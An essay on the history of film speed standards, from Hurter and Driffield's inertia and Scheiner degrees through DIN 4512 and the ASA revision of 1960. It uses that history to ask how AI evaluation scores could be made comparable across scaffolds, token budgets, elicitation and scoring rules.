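# Film speed and shutter standards, and whether AI evaluations can be made comparable in the same way

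## What has to match before two measurements can be compared

Film speed is a number for how little light a film needs to record a picture. Photographers use it to decide how long to leave the shutter open and how wide to open the lens before they can see the result, so a misleading number spoils pictures. From the 1880s, makers of glass plates, and later of film, rated their products on rival scales, using different tests and different development, so a buyer could not tell which of two makers' plates was faster. Germany adopted a national standard in 1934, Britain and the United States followed in the 1940s, and an international standard combined the three national standards in 1974.

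An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, using a stated set of tasks and a scoring rule. Developers publish evaluation scores with each new model, but they select different tasks, use different software around the model and set different limits on how long it may work. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same institution, then named the Bureau of Standards, had encountered this problem in photography a century earlier. In *Sensitometry of Photographic Emulsions*, a survey of American plates and films from the early 1920s, Davis and Walters complained that people in the field worked to different standards, so their data were "not directly comparable".

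Photographic standards removed most of the confusion over film speed. Can standards do the same for AI evaluations, and which differences between two published scores would remain?

### Why a film has no natural speed

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches a plate or film, roughly its intensity multiplied by the time it acts. Kodak's *Basic Photographic Sensitometry Workbook* (2006) gives the example of light at 75 millilux falling on film for a fifteenth of a second, which makes an exposure of 5 millilux-seconds. The multiplication is only approximate because very weak light has less effect than the product suggests. For example, a plate darkens more in one second at 100 units of intensity than in 100 seconds at one unit. Photographers measure changes in exposure in stops. A stop is a doubling or halving, whether it comes from the shutter or the lens. Kodak prefers to keep "stop"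 for the lens and use "step" for other changes, but "stop" is the usual word for both.

An exposed film shows no image until a chemical bath, the developer, turns the exposed grains into dark silver. Density measures how dark the film is, as the base-10 logarithm of its opacity. A patch that lets through a tenth of the light has a density of 1, and one that lets through a hundredth has a density of 2.

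To find out how a plate responds to light, a tester gives a strip of it a series of exposures, each double the last, then develops it and measures the density of each patch. The graph of density against the logarithm of exposure is the characteristic curve, which Ferdinand Hurter and Vero Driffield introduced in 1890. In an example from Davis and Walters, the first doublings raise density by only 0.03, then 0.05, then 0.12. Photographers call this flat beginning the toe. On the straight stretch that follows, every doubling adds 0.25, and the negative keeps the scene's differences in brightness in proportion. Higher up, on the shoulder, the gain per doubling shrinks from 0.23 to 0.10, until more light makes no difference.

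A fast plate needs little exposure to produce a given result, but the curve doesn't determine which result to use. It could be a barely visible trace, a certain density, or a slope steep enough to separate the tones in the shadows. Each corresponds to a different point on the curve. The speed criterion is the rule for choosing that point, and the plate's speed is a constant divided by the exposure there. Hurter and Driffield extended the straight part of the curve down to the exposure axis and used the exposure where the two met, which they called the inertia.

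Development complicates this because it changes the curve. When Davis and Walters developed strips of one plate for 3, 6 and 12 minutes, the straight part grew steeper each time. This didn't change the speed on the plates Hurter and Driffield tested, because the extended lines all met the axis at the same point. But in 1931 Davis and Neeland reported in *An Experimental Study of Several Methods of Representing Photographic Sensitivity* that an emulsion (the light-sensitive coating) had rarely behaved this way in twenty years of work at the Bureau. They rated five kinds of plate by three criteria, at development times from 1 to 22 minutes. One criterion used the point in the toe where the slope reaches 0.20. The other two extended the steepest part of the curve down to one of two baselines. An American plate developed for three minutes rated 2,000, 1,380 or 2,690, depending on the criterion.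 After 22 minutes, the same plate rated 1,550, 910 or 2,630. Davis and Neeland concluded that "no single value is adequate" and recommended a curve of sensitivity against development time, although for rougher work they would accept values at three well-chosen times.

### What goes into an evaluation score

In the simplest evaluation, a model answers questions and its answers are marked against a key. Many current evaluations instead test agents, which work through a job in many steps, running commands and editing files. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states that a test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

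The scaffold can account for a very large share of a score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows, fetched every page of the data and submitted the final answer. Kimi and Claude, two models from different developers, each scored 97.5, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring rule was also at fault, because it graded the form of the submission without checking whether the values were correct. This case is extreme, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever two teams test different models, each in its own best scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which uses a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, points out that the difference between the two scores then reflects both the models and the scaffolds.

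A token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on one task. The attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the task is unfinished. A language model also picks each token partly at random, and sampling parameters such as temperature control how randomly. The same model can therefore pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, notes that answers still vary, for instance because of how a provider's computers batch requests. Testers therefore run several attempts at each task, and need a scoring rule that averages the results, counts the best one, or requires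 every attempt to succeed.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups the settings, tools and token limits under "operational context". The broader term "test conditions" covers everything other than the model, or the film, that affects the result.

Testers adjust some of these conditions on purpose. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways to do it: better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, a scaffold, and several copies of the model criticising one another. The gains can match those from training with five to twenty times as much computation. Testing a model without elicitation is a bit like looking at exposed film before it is developed,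 because the tester sees only what the processing brings out. The institute has also come to a position very close to Davis and Neeland's on plates. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's capability is "not a single score but a curve", plotted against the computation the model may use.

### Units, criteria and conditions

Sometimes two measurements differ only because they use different units, which is harmless because a formula can convert one to the other. An oven set to 180 °C is as hot as one set to 356 °F. Some of the disagreement over plate speeds was of this kind. Hurter and Driffield calculated a plate's speed by dividing 34 by its inertia, while the Bureau of Standards divided 10 by it. Multiplying a Bureau speed by 3.4 therefore converts it to the older scale, so a plate rated 275 by the Bureau would be 935 on Hurter and Driffield's scale. Similarly, in AI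 evaluations, a score of 80% correct and an error rate of 20% describe the same result.

A mismatch of criteria looks similar but is much worse. Suppose two estate agents advertise the "size" of a flat in square metres, but one counts the balcony and the thickness of the walls while the other counts only the floor inside. No table can convert one agent's figures into the other's, because the difference varies from flat to flat. Davis and Walters describe two photographic plates with the same problem. The plates are practically equal in speed when judged by the exposure that gives a just visible image, but when judged by inertia, one rates 380 and the other 170. This is because the slower plate has a long toe, which lets it show a faint image early. A conversion table would have to turn the same visible-image speed into both 380 and 170.

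"Success rate" can also mean two different things. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every task, while another always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. On a single attempt, both score 75%. Over three attempts, the first agent scores about 98% on pass@3 and 42% on pass^3, while the second still scores 75% on both. The first agent therefore ranks higher on pass@3 and lower on pass^3, and nobody could work out one ranking from the other without the results on each task.

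METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has catalogued rules of this sort for the curve that relates an agent's score to the money spent running it. A tester can report the score at a fixed level of spending, the score where the curve levels off, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. These are effectively speed criteria. If two agents' curves cross, the choice of rule can change which agent ranks higher.

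In a mismatch of test conditions, the quantity and the unit agree but the circumstances differ, as when one person is weighed before breakfast and another after dinner in a winter coat. A correction could account for the coat, but no single correction for development time would work for all photographic plates, because longer development can lower the measured speed of one plate and raise that of another. In Davis and Neeland's tables, by the slope criterion alone, an American plate of medium speed has a speed of 1,095 after four minutes in the developer, and an English panchromatic plate has a speed of 760. After fourteen minutes, the American plate's speed is 870 and the English plate's is 1,230.

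Token budgets raise the same difficulty. UK AISI rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On AISI's computer-security tasks, one recent model's figure rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so again a single correction can't work for all models.

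The line between criteria and conditions is partly a matter of definition. Someone who says "capability within 2.5 million tokens" has made the token budget part of what is measured, rather than a condition of the measurement. That is legitimate, but it has to be explicit, or two people will use "capability" for different quantities.

### Agreeing, fixing, disclosing

Agreeing on a unit is the easiest remedy, since it needs no new tests and almost any choice will do. The Bureau picked 10 as its constant simply so that the usual plate speeds would be whole numbers. But a shared unit helps only if everyone already measures the same thing.

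Fixing the test conditions means that everyone runs the same test. The Bureau's own procedure went as far as using a lamp filtered to the colour of average noon sunlight in Washington, a thermostat on the developing bath, and test plates turning in silver cages at 40 revolutions a minute. A fixed test also has to settle the criterion for reading a number off the result. But conditions that suit one product may suit another badly. For AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. This is because testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It is reasonable to want both identical conditions and each model's best performance, but a single test may not provide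 both.

With disclosure, testers can use any method as long as they publish it. Under the same guidance, evaluators should record the version of the model, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and the scoring settings. If a tester publishes a whole curve of sensitivity against development time, as Davis and Neeland wanted, readers can look up the figure for the development time they use, though the tester has still chosen the criterion. Ordinary disclosure is less useful, because a photographer who learns that one laboratory developed its plates for four minutes and another for fourteen knows not to compare the two speeds but still does not know which plate is faster.

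## Rival plate speeds and the German standard of 1934

### Multiples and numbered squares

Until about 1880 most photographers used wet collodion plates, which they coated themselves and exposed before the coating dried. Gelatine dry plates came ready-made from a factory, and their makers advertised each plate's speed as a multiple of wet collodion's, so a "ten times" plate was meant to be ten times as fast. But wet collodion had no fixed speed, so the multiple depended as much on the collodion plate used for comparison as on the plate being sold. Alfred Hitchins, who ran the research laboratory of Ansco, an American maker of film and photographic paper, wrote in *Maintaining Photographic Standards* (1917) that these ratings had "no real meaning".

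In 1880 Leon Warnerke, a Polish engineer living in London, replaced the collodion plate with a testing device, a screen of 25 numbered squares, each containing more pigment than the last. The tester placed the screen against a plate, burned a fixed length of magnesium ribbon to make a tablet of luminous paint glow, and exposed the plate to the glow. After development, the last number still visible was the plate's speed.

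Anyone with a screen and a tablet could repeat the test, but the results varied because no two screens matched, the pigment held back some colours more than others, and the paint faded between the burning of the ribbon and the exposure. The size of Warnerke's steps is also unclear. According to Hitchins, each square passed a third less light than the one before, which makes a plate numbered 27 about five times as fast as one numbered 23. Other descriptions have speed doubling every three numbers, which makes the 27 plate only two and a half times as fast. Seed brand plates still used these two numbers in 1917.

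Better screens would have helped, but Davis and Walters had four objections to any test that relies on a just-visible image. Observers disagree about what is just visible. The image is too faint to show in a print, so it plays no part in an ordinary picture. A plate that develops quickly seems faster than one that develops slowly, even if the slow one would need less exposure once both had reached the same contrast. Their most serious objection was that a plate with a long toe seems much faster than it is.

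### Hurter and Driffield's inertia

Ferdinand Hurter, a Swiss chemist, and Vero Driffield, an English engineer, worked for the same alkali manufacturer in Widnes, in north-west England. Driffield persuaded Hurter to take up photography in 1876, and Hurter could not bear the guesswork it involved. They began by measuring daylight. *The Photographic Researches of Ferdinand Hurter and Vero C. Driffield* (1920), a memorial volume edited by W. B. Ferguson, describes an instrument that recorded the strength of daylight from moment to moment on strips of photographic paper. They also made slide rules for calculating exposures. Hurter chose the constant in their speed formula, 34, to suit an instrument he had designed.

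Hurter and Driffield based their speed criterion on what they thought photography was for. The Cinematographic Annual (1930), a film-industry yearbook, quotes Hurter's view that photography's function was to produce permanent images "as true to nature as possible". A negative is true to nature in this sense only on the straight part of the characteristic curve, so they derived a plate's speed from that part and ignored the toe.

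Hitchins describes how a manufacturer's laboratory was running the test by 1917. Two strips of a plate sat side by side behind a spinning wheel with nine openings, each half as wide as the next, so each strip received nine exposures that doubled at each step. The tester developed one strip for twice as long as the other, at 65 °F, and measured the density of every patch with a photometer. The tester then subtracted the density of an unexposed edge, plotted a curve for each strip and read off its inertia. An inertia of 0.2 on both strips gave a speed of 34 divided by 0.2, or 170.

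The second strip was used to detect the effect of bromide. Potassium bromide, whether left in the emulsion or added to the developer, restrains development and lowers the measured speed, but this effect weakens as development continues. In Hitchins's example, the strip developed for less time gave a speed of 68 and the other gave 113. A geometrical construction then estimated where the reading would settle if development continued long enough to overcome the bromide. The result was 157, which Hitchins considered the true speed. A maker who developed only one strip could have advertised either 68 or 113 and honestly called it an H & D speed, the name for numbers on this scale.

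The light source was another weak point. Hurter and Driffield used a standard candle, whose light is orange-red. This mattered little for ordinary plates, which respond mainly to blue and violet, but makers were also selling plates dyed to respond to yellow and red. Testing these by candlelight gave speeds five or six times too high. Hitchins preferred an acetylene flame behind a blue-violet filter, while German laboratories generally used a lamp that burned amyl acetate and British ones a pentane lamp. A 1925 revision of the method changed the light source, and a 1928 revision changed the light source, the developer and the constant. By then, two plates with the same H & D number could have been tested in quite different ways.

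### The dispute over their method

Hurter and Driffield published their main paper in May 1890. In July William Abney, an army captain and a leading authority on photography, published a paper in the same journal on the accuracy of the grease-spot photometer, the instrument the pair used to measure density. Hurter and Driffield replied in the same issue. Three more papers on photometers followed in 1891, and Hurter was still answering Abney in 1893. Driffield filled a book with press cuttings from these years. Ferguson left most of the pair's letters to the photographic press out of their memorial volume, explaining that the letters' interest was "chiefly polemical" and that they would have filled two more volumes.

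Doubts about the photometer were reasonable. Hitchins later called the grease-spot type unsuitable for photographic measurement, and the final version of Hurter and Driffield's photometer had a different optical head.

There is less evidence about the plate makers. Ron Callender, who found a pile of the pair's letters at the Royal Photographic Society, wrote about the quarrels in the society's journal in 2012. Rafal Lukawiecki's forum post *Hurter and Driffield* summarises Callender's article and says that many makers dreaded an independent, scientific measurement of their products. Another forum member doubted this, pointing to a 1907 book in which Samuel Sheppard and Kenneth Mees, then young researchers, wrote that others had cast considerable doubt on the original experiments and that they would repeat them more accurately. The makers may well have had commercial reasons to resist, but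 the scientific reasons to hesitate are much better documented.

### Scheiner's degrees

In 1894 the German astronomer Julius Scheiner went back to the visible image and rated a plate by the smallest exposure that visibly darkened it after development. His scale ran from 1 to 20 degrees and covered a hundredfold range of speed. Each of the nineteen one-degree steps therefore multiplied speed by about 1.27 (the nineteenth root of 100), and three degrees slightly more than doubled it.

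Scheiner designed the scale for plates used in astronomy, and this criterion suits them because an astronomer mostly needs to know whether a faint star will leave any mark at all. A portrait photographer needs to know how much light will separate the tones of a dark coat, and a plate that does well by one measure can do badly by the other.

Davis and Walters rated two plates 380 and 170 by inertia, but the plates would have about the same speed in Scheiner degrees. Using Hurter and Driffield's constant changes the ratings to 1,293 and 577, in the same ratio, but no constant could convert H & D numbers into Scheiner degrees.

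Davis and Walters wrote that one plate was "actually more than twice as fast" as the other, but they were judging speed by correct rendering of tones. The two might be equally fast for recording faint stars. They also differed in the range of brightness they could reproduce, which no speed number would show. The faster plate could reproduce a scene whose brightest part was 132 times as bright as its darkest, while the slower one was limited to a ratio of about 10.

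Davis and Walters had the data to help buyers. In the spring of 1920 the Bureau had tested about 90 brands of American plates and films for the government, all by the same method. But it published the results without naming the brands or their makers. A brand's speed could be expected to vary by 5 to 25 per cent between batches, and the Bureau lacked the resources to keep testing new batches and publishing averages. Davis and Walters did report that some of the names on the boxes were meaningless and others misleading, and that some makers sold practically identical plates as different brands.

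### Three ways to replace the inertia

By 1931 inertia had become a less reliable measure of speed. On most emulsions it now shifted with development time, which Davis and Neeland put down to changes in manufacturing, and many curves no longer had a straight part long enough to be useful.

Davis and Neeland used the name "sensitivity indices" for the speeds from their three criteria. They based the slope index on a slope of 0.20 in the toe. For the zero-line index, they extended the steepest part of the curve down to a density of zero, and for the fog-line index, only to the density of the fog. Fog is the darkening that appears even where no light has fallen.

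The choice of index could decide which country's plate was rated faster. After six minutes in the developer, a fast German plate had a slope index of 1,950 and a fast American one 1,860. The American plate led by 1,050 to 775 on the fog-line index and by 1,820 to 1,200 on the zero-line index, so each maker could have used the same strips and developer to advertise its plate as the faster one.

The indices could also move in opposite directions when a single plate was developed for longer. Between 4 and 22 minutes, an English panchromatic plate rose from 760 to 1,320 on the slope index but fell from 450 to 310 on the fog-line index. An earlier finding by the German chemist Robert Luther helps to explain this: the slope of the curve directly above the inertia is roughly half its steepest slope. Longer development made the English plate's curve steeper, so half the steepest slope rose from 0.40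 at 4 minutes to 0.92 at 22. In effect, the fog-line index measured speed at a steeper point on the curve as development went on, while the slope index always measured it where the slope was 0.20.

Davis and Neeland rejected the zero-line index because it can rise when nothing useful has changed. If two plates have identical curves, except that one sits higher on the graph, their negatives would give identical prints with a suitable adjustment in printing. But the line extended from the higher curve reaches zero at a smaller exposure, so that plate gets a higher speed.

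For general purposes, Davis and Neeland preferred the slope index, although it too depends on an arbitrary number, the required slope. One American plate, developed for eight minutes, had an index of 1,260 for a required slope of 0.10, 975 for 0.20 and 795 for 0.30. They thought the best slope to require depended partly on the contrast of the subject and of the printing material.

### Scheiner inflation

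Meanwhile, German manufacturers were printing Scheiner degrees on their boxes. The Austrian chemist Josef Maria Eder had modified Scheiner's method to make it more practical, but it still did not meet the industry's needs, and each maker worked out the degrees in its own way. According to the introduction to the German standard of 1934, a maker often simply compared its product with a competitor's and chose a number accordingly. The results no longer had any connection to Scheiner's test, and the numbers gradually rose.

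Suppose two makers sell equally fast films with a real speed of 20 degrees, and one prints 21 on its box. The other compares the two films, decides that its own is at least as good and prints 22, and the first responds with 23. Neither film has changed, but the speed printed on the first maker's box is now twice the real one. A photographer who trusts it will give the film half the light it needs and lose detail in the shadows.

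This could happen without anyone changing the scale. A degree was still supposed to be a factor of 1.27. Because the makers appeared to be using a common unit, the problem was probably harder to notice than if each had invented its own. A benchmark for AI models could have the same problem if developers kept its name and percentage scale but changed the tasks or the scoring.

### The Dresden congress

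The Eighth International Congress of Photography met in Dresden from 3 to 8 August 1931. Germany was in a financial crisis, and for a time it was uncertain whether the congress could go ahead. Sheppard, who had checked Hurter and Driffield's experiments a quarter-century earlier, reported on it in *Résumé of the Proceedings of the Dresden International Photographic Congress* (1932).

The national committees already agreed on one test condition, the light. An American committee had proposed a lamp and filter at the Paris congress of 1925, and the British had accepted them in 1928. Davis and Neeland used a combination of this kind, a lamp at a colour temperature of 2,360 K with a filter that made its light resemble sunlight. At Dresden the remaining national committees accepted the American proposal. The committees did not agree on how to give the plate its graded exposures, develop it, measure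 its density or turn the result into a number.

The German standards committee for photographic technology came with proposals for all of these. It said that uncontrolled speed numbers on photographic goods had forced it to act, and people at the congress summed up the situation as "Scheiner inflation". The proposals were as follows:

| Part of the test | German proposal |
|---|---|
| Light | The American lamp and daylight filter |
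| Graded exposures | A wedge with steps of increasing density, used with a drop shutter |
| Development | A prescribed metol-hydroquinone solution, brushed over the plate in a tray, to a so-called "optimal" development |
| Density measurement | In diffused light, with details to follow |
| Speed criterion | The exposure that gives a density of 0.1 above fog |

The American and British delegations thought it too early to apply such standards in industry. They also objected to the step wedge and the proposed speed number. Sheppard's report concedes that a density of 0.1 above fog very roughly approximates the idea of a minimum slope, but adds that even a number based on slope would be inadequate for some uses of some materials.

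Unlike the Bureau's spinning wheel, which kept the intensity of the light constant and varied the time, a wedge varies the intensity and keeps the time constant. A camera does the same, since it exposes every part of the plate for the same time. Davis and Walters had considered varying the intensity but rejected it because the speeds would apply only to the exposure time used in the test, and because accurate equipment would be very complicated. Hitchins, too, reported that laboratories seldom used wedges.

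Only seven weeks before the congress, the Americans Davis and Neeland had finished their paper, which argued against giving speed as a single value. But German researchers had already discussed the question at a meeting in May 1930, where speakers argued that, for the moment, a simple, unambiguous description good enough for practical use mattered more than a scientifically exhaustive one. A single number left out a good deal, as the Bureau's curves showed, but the boxes already carried single numbers, and delay would have left the makers free to choose them.

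According to Sheppard's report, the proposals, somewhat modified, would go to the national committees as the German committee's own, and the national committees would have six months to comment. If they generally approved, a small international committee would spend another six months working out methods for commercial use. This was weaker than the approval that some later accounts say the congress gave the German standard.

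### What DIN 4512 fixed

Germany went ahead with its own standard, DIN 4512, in January 1934. The German standards body lists it as a method for determining the speed of negative materials for pictorial photography (DIN, 1934), so it did not establish which plate was best for photographing stars.

The standard kept the criterion of a density of 0.1 above fog. A patch at this density lets through about 79 per cent as much light as an unexposed part of the same film, a small difference that a photometer can measure. This answered Davis and Walters's first objection to visible-image tests, that observers disagree. Measuring from the fog also avoided the false gains of the zero-line index. The long toe remained a difficulty. On the typical curve that Davis and Walters published, density reaches 0.08 in the toe and 0.20 after one more doubling of exposure, so the DIN point still falls well short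 of the straight part. Two films with equal DIN speeds could therefore differ in how well they separated shadow tones.

Development was harder to standardise. Davis and Neeland found that three of their five plates reached or nearly reached their highest slope index after three to six minutes, while the index was still rising at 22 minutes for a panchromatic plate and a slow "process" plate used for copying line drawings. A fixed development time would therefore have favoured some products over others. If "optimal" development meant developing each material until it reached its highest speed, the German proposal avoided this problem, but it measured some films under conditions that few photographers would use.

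The new degrees looked like Scheiner's but had a simpler definition. A film's number was ten times the base-10 logarithm of its relative speed, so a difference of twenty degrees meant a factor of exactly 100 in speed, and three degrees meant almost exactly a doubling. Makers at first wrote the number as a fraction, such as 18/10° DIN for a logarithm of 1.8. One degree was a factor of 1.26, about the upper end of the ordinary variation between batches that Davis and Walters had reported, so a finer scale would have implied more precision than the factories could achieve.

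More importantly, a degree once again referred to a particular test. German makers could no longer base a DIN number on a competitor's rating alone, and buyers could compare two films that had both been tested this way. Elsewhere, versions of the Scheiner scale stayed in use for years. In the United States, Weston, a maker of exposure meters, had been publishing its own film ratings since 1932.

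## The American film speed standard and its revision in 1960

### Ratings from the makers of exposure meters

In August 1932 Weston released one of the first photoelectric exposure meters. Light from the scene fell on a cell, whose current moved a needle, and a dial converted the reading into a shutter time and a lens opening. As *The Photronic Photographic Exposure Meter* (1933) describes, the user first had to set the dial to the speed of the film. Even an accurate meter would give bad exposures if the film's rating was wrong, and its owner would probably blame the meter. Film manufacturers tended to overstate their films' speeds, so Weston tested most of the films on sale and published its own ratings. General Electric, which also made meters, started a rival list in about 1937.

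Glen C. Anderson of General Electric explained in The International Photographer (1941) why the company had not adopted an older scale. Film manufacturers had used the most favourable Scheiner values. Anderson wrote that the DIN standard specified the density at which to read the speed but not exactly how to develop the film. Inertia did not work for fast films with scarcely any straight part in their curves. A fast film and a slower one could also have the same inertia if their curves shared a straight part. General Electric's values took account of both the toe and the straight part, and Anderson told photographers to adjust them if they preferred denser or thinner negatives.

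Weston accounted for differences in development by publishing more than one speed number per film. In late 1938 Agfa Motion Picture Topics, a magazine from the film manufacturer Agfa, reported that Weston's new chart was the first to state the development behind each rating. The chart had eleven groups, most of them for a particular use. Weston developed roll films for five minutes in a named developer, press films until the straight part of the curve reached a slope of 1.2, and portrait films until it reached only 0.9. Agfa's Superpan Press film rated 100 in the roll-film group and 125 in the press group. These ratings gave much less information than the full curve Davis and Neeland had wanted, but a press photographer could look up a number for press development.

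The meter makers Weston and General Electric had also added their own scales. A later conversion table, *Comparison of Emulsion-Speed Values*, lists a film rated 100 under the American standard as Weston 80, General Electric 120, H & D 2,000 and 21/10° DIN. According to its footnote, the table is only a rough guide because the systems have different premises, methods and test conditions. Weston rated film bought on the open market and stored for three months, while the American number came from the manufacturer's test of new film. Film usually loses speed as it ages, so the two tests could give different results for the same product.

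### Judging the print instead of the negative

Earlier speed criteria all relied on somebody's idea of which part of the curve mattered. Loyd Jones of Kodak tried to find out by showing people prints. His 1939 paper on the experiments defined a film's speed by the least exposure that gives a negative "from which an excellent print can be made". The photography forum thread *speed point, 0.1 over base plus fog or 1/3 of gamma?* quotes the paper at length.

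To compare films fairly, Jones needed to photograph the same scene at many exposures on each film. Outdoor light changes too quickly for this, and a live model cannot hold a pose long enough or repeat it exactly on another day. According to one forum member's reading of the paper, the team made transparencies from original negatives and photographed them with a copying camera, using a range of exposures on several films. They made prints from the resulting negatives, and observers picked the prints closest to how they imagined the original scene had looked.

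Print quality improved with exposure up to a point and then levelled off. Beyond that point, observers disagreed about whether more exposure made the prints slightly better or slightly worse. The speed of the film depended on the exposure at which quality levelled off. Photographers came to call the print made at that exposure the "first excellent print".

Jones compared the judges' results with the existing laboratory criteria. Speeds based on inertia were not proportional to the speeds from the print judgements, and Jones wrote that a low fixed density, the kind of criterion DIN used, would not match them either. Jones had better evidence than Hurter and Driffield or Scheiner had for their choices, because he tested each criterion against the pictures people want. But the judges were looking for a faithful rendering of an ordinary scene, and a different instruction might have produced a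 different speed.

Nobody could run a panel like this for every new film, because the labour of making the prints and having enough people judge them was, in Jones's word, "prohibitive". The next task was to find a point on the characteristic curve that would predict the panel's judgments. Jones and C. N. Nelson published a comparison of candidate points in 1940.

### The fractional gradient

Their criterion compares the slope of the curve in the shadows with its average slope over the whole picture. ISO's *Method for Determining Photographic Speed and Exposure Index* (1955), a recommendation based on the American standard of 1947, explains how to apply it.

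In a normal scene, the brightest part is about 128 times as bright as the darkest. A typical amateur camera of the time reduced this range to about 32 to 1 at the film, or 1.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The tester therefore slides a window 1.5 log units wide along the curve from left to right until the slope at its low end is 0.30 times the average slope across it. The exposure at the low end is the speed point, and the speed is 1 divided by that exposure.

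If the average slope is 0.60, the speed point is where the slope reaches 0.18. If longer development raises the average to 0.80, the required slope rises to 0.24, whereas Davis and Neeland's slope index would have required 0.20 in both cases. A ratio makes sense because printers choose their paper to suit the contrast of the negative. A high-contrast negative needs a softer paper, which also reduces the contrast of the shadows, so the shadows need a steeper slope in the negative.

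The American Standards Association (ASA) adopted the fractional gradient in 1943. Its numbers were arithmetic, like those of Weston and General Electric, so a film rated 200 needed half as much light as a film rated 100. Photographers set their meters to an "exposure index", which was the speed divided by four. For example, a film with its speed point at 0.005 lux-seconds had a speed of 200 and an exposure index of 50. Dividing by four made the numbers consistent with those already used on meters and left a margin for errors in metering, processing and camera handling.

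ISO's version also used notation to separate the criterion from the test conditions. Anyone who used the fractional gradient could write a zero in front of the speed, as in 0200, but only a tester who also followed the prescribed exposure and development could add the letters "ISO". A similar mark on an AI score could show whether a tester followed the whole test procedure or only its scoring rule.

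### The case against speed numbers

An article in Agfa Motion Picture Topics, published no later than June 1940, called film speed numbers "of very limited value", especially in their existing form.

The article mainly objected that photographers do not work under laboratory conditions. A laboratory tests each film in fresh developer at a controlled temperature, but photographers reuse developer to save money. Each film releases bromide into the solution, which slows the films that follow. The loss of speed depends on how much film has been developed, how heavily it was exposed and which developer is used, so the article considered a fixed correction impossible. It also argued that nobody had established what a correctly exposed negative was, and that a rough idea of a film's speed was enough because exposures that differed by a factor of three gave negatives that were hardly distinguishable.

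Jones's experiments answered the second complaint, at least for ordinary pictures. The first was harder to answer, because a standard can fix how film is developed in the test but not how photographers develop it. The argument from tolerance seems weaker as a case against speed numbers altogether, because the article itself put the combined errors of ordinary practice at more than three to one, which leaves no room for further error from a misleading number on the box.

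Jones's curve of print quality also showed that a photographer could give film much more exposure than the first excellent print required without much harm, but that giving less made the print worse. It therefore made sense to recommend too much exposure rather than too little, and the only question was how large the excess should be.

### Taking out the safety factor

The exposure index was a quarter of the speed, but films did not necessarily receive four times the exposure they needed, because exposure also depended on how the meter was calibrated. Nelson determined the margin by calculation and experiment in *Safety Factors in Camera Exposures* (1960). With an accurate meter, shutter and lens, the safety factor for an average sunlit scene was about 2.4, or one and a quarter stops.

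By then, many photographers were using small negatives that needed a lot of enlargement, and the extra exposure made their prints visibly grainier and less sharp. It also made the negatives harder to print. According to a magazine article from the time of the change, reproduced on the website Photomemorabilia, photographers were already setting their meters above the official figure. Some makers had begun to quote two speeds for each film, the official one and another for "minimum correct exposure".

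In April 1960 the ASA issued a new standard that cut the safety factor to slightly more than 1.2, the same as for colour slide film. This roughly doubled the speed numbers of black-and-white negative films, although the films had not changed.

The change soon caused confusion. In December 1960 the magazine *35mm and Sub-Miniature Photography* printed a letter from Geoffrey Perry of Bishop's Stortford, who had bought some Ilford HP3 film. The carton gave its speed as ASA 200 and the leaflet inside gave it as ASA 400. Ilford's *Revised Film Speed Meter Settings* (1960), printed as a reply, explained that the American standard had changed and stressed that "the materials themselves remain unchanged". It listed the old and new settings for four films:

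| Ilford film | Old ASA | New ASA | Old DIN | New DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 400 | 800 | 27° | 30° |
| HP3 | 200 | 400 | 24° | 27° |
| FP3 Series 2 | 64 | 125 | 19° | 22° |
| Pan F | 25 | 50 | 15° | 18° |

A shop could therefore have an old box of HPS and a new box of HP3 on the same shelf, both marked ASA 400, although HPS was twice as fast. Setting the meter to 400 for both would do little damage, since the HPS would get the old, generous exposure. A photographer who had heard about the change might make a more dangerous mistake by doubling a number that the maker had already doubled. With a safety factor of only 1.2, the film would then get about 60 per cent of the exposure it needed.

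Ilford raised its recommended DIN and British settings at the same time, before the German and British standards had changed. It headed the new figures "Meter Settings for minimum exposure", but a photographer who compared an Ilford film with a German one by their DIN numbers could easily have thought the Ilford film was twice as fast as it was. Germany revised its standard in 1961 and Britain in 1963. Colour films kept their old ratings because the new standard did not cover them, so black-and-white films suddenly seemed much faster by comparison.

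### The return of the fixed density

The 1960 standard also replaced the fractional gradient with a density of 0.1 above fog, the density DIN had used since 1934. Jones had rejected this kind of criterion twenty years earlier, so the change looks like a step backwards.

The 1960 revision dropped the fractional gradient for two reasons. First, the textbook *The Theory of the Photographic Process*, quoted in *speed point, 0.1 over base plus fog or 1/3 of gamma?*, explains that the fractional gradient requires two measurements of slope, and small errors in these can produce a large error in the speed. In practice, these errors outweighed the method's theoretical advantage. Second, the American committees that began work on the revision in 1957 believed that giving up the fractional gradient would remove a serious obstacle to international agreement.

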